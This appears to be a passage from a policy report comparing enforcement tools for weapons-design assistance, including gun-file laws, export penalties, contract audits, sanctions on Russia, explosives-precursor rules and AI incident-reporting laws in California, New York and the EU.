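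Inspectors general audit and investigate US government departments from within, and also report to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can employ people with security clearances to read a classified contract or examine how a manufacturer used a model, which an AI company usually can't do. But the office is less independent than a court. The defence secretary can block some of its work on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

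Published procurement conditions could take effect soonest, because the Pentagon already sets conditions for its suppliers. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum is one such public condition, although it restricts suppliers, not the government. The Pentagon could publish the other AI clauses in its contracts without revealing any weapon's design. It could also require suppliers to disclose known faults in engineering work and to give long notice before withdrawing a model or changing their terms. The notice period would address the government's reasonable concern about continuity, and a supplier that still objected could leave at the end of it. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and it would be easier to verify that the terms were the same if the whole contract were public.

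For weapons production, this division of responsibility seems better than letting either the government or the supplier make every final decision. Elected governments would decide which weapons to build, while suppliers could decline the work but not dictate how it continued without them. An inspector general could check the records and report to legislators, so neither governments nor suppliers would be the only judge of whether the AI's contribution was safe.

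## Which enforcement tools have worked?

Usage policies, export licences and contract terms restrain people only if someone enforces them. Enforcement is realistic when someone can detect the violation, a person or company within reach of the law is liable for it, the penalty matters to them, legitimate work can continue, and blocked users have few alternatives.

Authorities have barely begun to enforce rules on AI design assistance, so most of the evidence comes from older attempts to control gun design files, technical data, electronics and chemicals.

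### Files for 3D-printed guns

A file for a printable gun is a complete weapon design that anyone can copy, which makes it a close precedent for AI answers about weapons. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, put files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, on its website. Within days the State Department warned that this might violate ITAR, and the company took the files down. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed on other sites. The company sued, and the federal government settled in 2018. Since 2021, posting a ready-to-print gun file on the open internet has generally required an export licence from the Commerce Department.

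In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action, according to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). The company stopped offering downloads and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. That November, the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who isn't registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The company has published the files online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

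The threat of prosecution changed an identifiable company's behavior, but it did much less to limit access to the files, since a New Jersey resident can look for copies elsewhere.

In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge to the law. Krause, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code used to express ideas, but not purely functional code. The company hadn't described its files in enough detail to show which kind they were. Krause also rejected the company's argument that the law was too vague, because the law covers only digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part.

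The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed has petitioned the Supreme Court, and New Jersey's restrictions stay in force in the meantime (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

The ruling gives governments more room to regulate functional code, though Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling also improves technology companies' chances of having their code protected. A law on missile software would be harder to write because the code that steers a rocket may also steer a survey drone, whereas legislators can define a gun file by what it prints.

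It is unclear whether any of these laws has reduced the number of printed guns. Police recovered about 1,600 homemade guns in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to federal figures reported by Lieb (2026) for the Associated Press. These figures don't separate printed guns from those assembled from kits.

### Punishing possession

Australia and the UK have tried to control the possession of gun designs as well as their distribution. The New South Wales Parliament (2015) made it a crime to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or electronic milling machine. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and people licensed to make the gun are exempt. South Australia's version took effect in February 2026. It covers electronic drawings, code and CAD files, according to South Australia Police's *New Legislation 3D Digital Blueprints for Firearms*.

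Like physical controls, a possession offence applies no matter where the design came from, even if an open-weight model produced it on the user's own computer, but authorities can enforce it only if someone finds the file.

Police have often found gun blueprints while investigating something more visible. The first person in Australia to face sentencing for possessing a blueprint had advertised his printed replica guns on Facebook, CIO reported. The Australian Federal Police later charged a 49-year-old man under a federal offence that became law in January 2026. They allege that he had been importing items consistent with gunmaking for two years. When they searched his home in July, they found gun parts and ammunition as well as blueprints.

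The UK's record is similar. The first person convicted there of making a gun with a 3D printer was sentenced to three years in prison in 2019, and police had found the parts while searching for drugs (Thompson, 2019, *First UK conviction for firearms manufacture using a 3D printer*). In a later London case, officers found the printer partway through making a component, according to Counter Terrorism Policing.

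Both British cases were about guns that someone had begun to make, because having the files was legal. Preet Kaur Gill, a member of Parliament who campaigned to change this, says the government's new offence covers making, adapting, importing and possessing templates for printed guns, and carries up to five years in prison. Parliament has passed it, but it appears not to have taken effect yet. It is narrower than the Australian offence in New South Wales because prosecutors must show circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that someone will use the template in a serious offence. Defendants can also avoid conviction by showing they neither intended nor suspected this. These limits better protect a curious engineer but make the offence harder to prove.

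Prison doesn't always deter offenders. In January 2026 an Australian court sentenced a 25-year-old to 18 months for possessing a printed gun part and a blueprint. He already had a 2020 conviction for similar offences, according to 2EC's *Olah sentenced to 18 months in jail over 3D gun offences* (2026). There appear to be no published figures on how many people police have charged with possession alone, or on whether making possession an offence has reduced downloads.

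### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California are now trying to control 3D printers themselves. New York's law, signed in May 2026, would require new printers to compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. The requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if an expert panel decides that the technology isn't ready.

California's bill became law on 26 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The campaign group Moms Demand Action says that ASTM, a standards organisation, has to act first. The state's Department of Justice then has two years to adopt performance standards, and manufacturers get further time to comply.

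Neither law has a record yet, and there are reasons to doubt that they will work well. California's law focuses on future sales, but Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, estimates that people worldwide already own more than 3 million printers. He told Lieb that the association supports both laws but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects false positives, such as an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for converting a rifle to automatic fire.

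A company that develops shape-matching software told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this job. That may be true for known parts. But a printer has even less information than an AI company, since it receives one shape at a time and can't query the user about the shape's purpose.

### Penalties for sharing technical data

Export law has a much longer record against companies. The table lists some of the best-known US cases that involved knowledge, drawings or design tools more than finished weapons.

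| Year | Who | What they shared | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ITT | Night-vision technical data, with recipients including some in China | $100 million and a guilty plea |
| 2009 | A University of Tennessee professor | Air Force drone research, with Chinese and Iranian students | Four years in prison |
| 2021 | Honeywell | Drawings of parts for military aircraft and engines | $13 million |
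| 2023 | 3D Systems | Customers' drawings, emailed to China for price quotes | About $27 million |
| 2024 | Boeing | Technical data that employees in China had downloaded | $51 million, for this and other violations |
| 2024 | RTX | Technical data and defence articles, in 750 alleged violations | $200 million |
| 2025 | Cadence | Chip-design tools, sold to a Chinese military university | Over $140 million and a guilty plea |

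The Cadence case is the closest to AI design assistance, because the American company sold the university tools for designing chips rather than the designs themselves. The US government had blacklisted the university in 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported nuclear weapons work. An AI company that knowingly sold a design model to the same customer would have trouble arguing that it was only providing software.

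It is less clear whether these penalties matter to the companies. RTX's $200 million penalty was about 0.25% of its sales that year, and the State Department let it spend half of it on improving compliance. Cadence paid about 3% of a year's revenue. But RTX also had to accept an outside compliance officer and audits, and a defence company that lost its export privileges altogether could lose most of its foreign business.

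Detection depends heavily on companies reporting their own violations. According to the State Department, Boeing and RTX disclosed theirs voluntarily, which regulators reward with lower penalties. Voluntary disclosure can work for AI companies only if they keep enough records to notice a violation. The process is also slow. Boeing's employees in China downloaded the files between 2013 and 2017, but the settlement came in 2024, when no penalty could retrieve them.

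No published penalty appears to be for an answer given by an AI model. Regulators may not need penalties to influence the large AI companies, since the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter made Anthropic switch off two models.

### Audits and false claims by contractors

Governments can also punish a manufacturer for breaking the terms of a contract. In the United States this often happens under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that lied to get paid. Whistleblowers can bring such cases themselves and receive a share.

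In 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of 110 for the security of its computer systems, but a consultant put the score at −142 the next year. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million. The security rules it had broken are the same kind that protect controlled technical data, so governments could enforce a duty to log AI use in much the same way.

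Inspections can fail for years if the paperwork is false. Employees of Sapa Profiles, an aluminium producer in Oregon, faked strength tests for 19 years, and some of the metal went to missile defence contractors. NASA traced the failure of two satellite launches, in 2009 and 2011, to the company's parts, and put its losses at more than $700 million. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $46 million to NASA, the Department of Defense and others, far less than NASA's losses alone. An audit of AI-assisted design would need to repeat some of the calculations, because a falsified log would look as orderly as an accurate one.

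### Electronics and machine tools in Russia

Russia has been the largest recent test of export controls on goods. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and others restricted sales of electronics and machine tools that the Russian arms industry uses.

Researchers can check the results by taking recovered weapons apart. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign components in 27 Russian military systems, most of them from American companies. This shows how much Russia depended on foreign electronics, but it is weaker evidence of how well the new controls worked, because the makers had probably bought many of the parts before the invasion.

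A North Korean missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv in January 2024 is stronger evidence of evasion. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, found more than 290 foreign electronic components in it, about three-quarters of them linked to American companies. Markings on the parts showed that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023. North Korea is one of the most heavily sanctioned countries in the world and has been under a UN arms embargo since 2006, yet it was still obtaining recently made parts.

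Trade data are less discouraging. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of priority "battlefield goods" from January to October 2023, only about 10% less than before the controls. But researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods to Russia by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold to other countries. If prices rose that much, the quantity Russia imported probably fell by more than the value did.

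The relocation detectors in Japanese machine tools can stop an owner from moving them, but a factory can still buy Chinese tools instead. The Financial Times found that China's monthly sales of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia grew about tenfold between February 2022 and July 2023.

Authorities have penalized some suppliers. Haas Automation, a Californian machine-tool maker, agreed in January 2025 to pay about $2.5 million over supplies to blacklisted companies in China and Russia. Such penalties give manufacturers good reason to check their distributors, but they are hard to impose on a third-country reseller that closes after a few shipments and reopens under another name.

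Whether a 10% fall and much higher prices count as success depends on the aim of the controls. They failed to stop Russian production, but they made it more expensive and may have lowered the quality of some weapons. Nobody can observe how many missiles Russia would have built without them.

### Explosives precursors

The EU's rules on explosives precursors are strict, but the evidence that they work is limited. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks with homemade explosives in five places, from Paris in 2015 to Lyon in 2019. All of them took place while the EU's first set of rules was in force. The attacks show that those rules could fail, but not how often they worked, because attack statistics don't include people who gave up when they tried to buy the chemicals.

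The Commission collects data on the current, stricter rules through a monitoring programme and was evaluating them in November 2025, but it appears not to have published the results. Comparing countries might help, since most member states ban the public from having the restricted chemicals, while Sweden licenses four of them and Portugal one, according to the Commission's list. Because attacks are so rare, the number of suspicious transactions reported and the number that led to an arrest would be better measures than the number of bombs.

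The rules interfere fairly little with legitimate work, since businesses can still buy what they need and hobbyists can often use a weaker product.

### What AI companies must report

AI companies now have some legal duties to report serious incidents, but those duties mostly begin after harm has happened. The table compares three laws that apply to developers of the most capable models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
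|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Catastrophic harm, or injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control; also some deception by a model | Similar serious incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and certain other serious harms |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
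| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to start in January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. The weapons part of the definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear arms. The attorney general enforces the law, according to National Law Review. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies don't have to tell the state's emergency office about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law leaves such disclosures to certain employees, whom it protects from retaliation.

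Anthropic probably had no duty under California's law to report the rocket developers in northern Yemen, because their weapons were conventional and, as far as the company knows, none reached the field. For the same reasons, a similar case would probably not count as a serious incident in the EU. By contrast, a European shop that refuses a suspicious order for chemicals must report it within 24 hours, even if nobody has made a bomb.

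An older provision of ITAR may be the closest thing to a duty to report weapons work. Anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of an unauthorised transfer of defence articles or technical data to China, Russia or certain other countries must tell the State Department immediately. If a model's answer counts as technical data, the duty could apply to an AI company that discovers its model has given such an answer to a Russian missile engineer, though nobody seems to have tested this.

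As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly known penalties under any of these laws for failing to report an AI incident. This is weak evidence of compliance, because California's law is less than a year old and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company had anything to report. The state's first summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Johnson (2025) reports that the summary will be anonymised, so the public won't learn which models were involved.

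### Companies, states and armed groups

Fines, audits and reporting duties work on organisations that have something to lose, such as a licence, a government contract or a reputation. These include Lockheed Martin, Anthropic and machine-tool exporters, but not the Houthis or the North Korean government, from whom a court is unlikely to collect a fine.

Enforcement reaches such groups only indirectly, through the companies they depend on. A ban removes an account, but Anthropic has seen a banned developer return within days. Controls on goods raise prices and cause delays. Criminal laws on design files can be enforced against an individual or a small cell in a country with working police, but hardly against an army. In the table, "untested" means there is no useful public record.

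| Tool | Can someone see the violation? | Is someone reachable liable? | Does the penalty matter? | Can legitimate work continue? | Are substitutes limited? | Effect on hostile states and armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company ban | On hosted models, sometimes | Rarely; it mainly closes accounts | Little, if the user can return | Mostly, but the error rate is unknown | No, though some are worse | Delay |
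| Reporting duty | Only if the company looks and keeps records | Yes, the AI company | Untested | Yes | Doesn't apply, since it blocks nothing | Warning to governments, untested |
| Export penalty | Often through self-disclosure, years later | Yes, for companies at home | Yes, though fines are small beside sales | Yes, at a cost | Partly; foreign suppliers remain | Fewer willing suppliers |
| Design-file offence | Mostly during a search for something else | Yes, for residents | Yes, but some reoffend | Depends on the exemptions | No, copies are easy to find | Almost none outside the country |
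| Goods control | At borders, or later in recovered weapons | Exporters yes, distant resellers rarely | Yes, for exporters | Mostly, with checks and licences | Partly; they cost more | Higher costs and delay |
| Contract audit | Yes, if auditors check the work itself | Yes, the manufacturer | Yes, it can lose money and contracts | Yes, if checks match the risk | Mostly; few other customers buy weapons | None |
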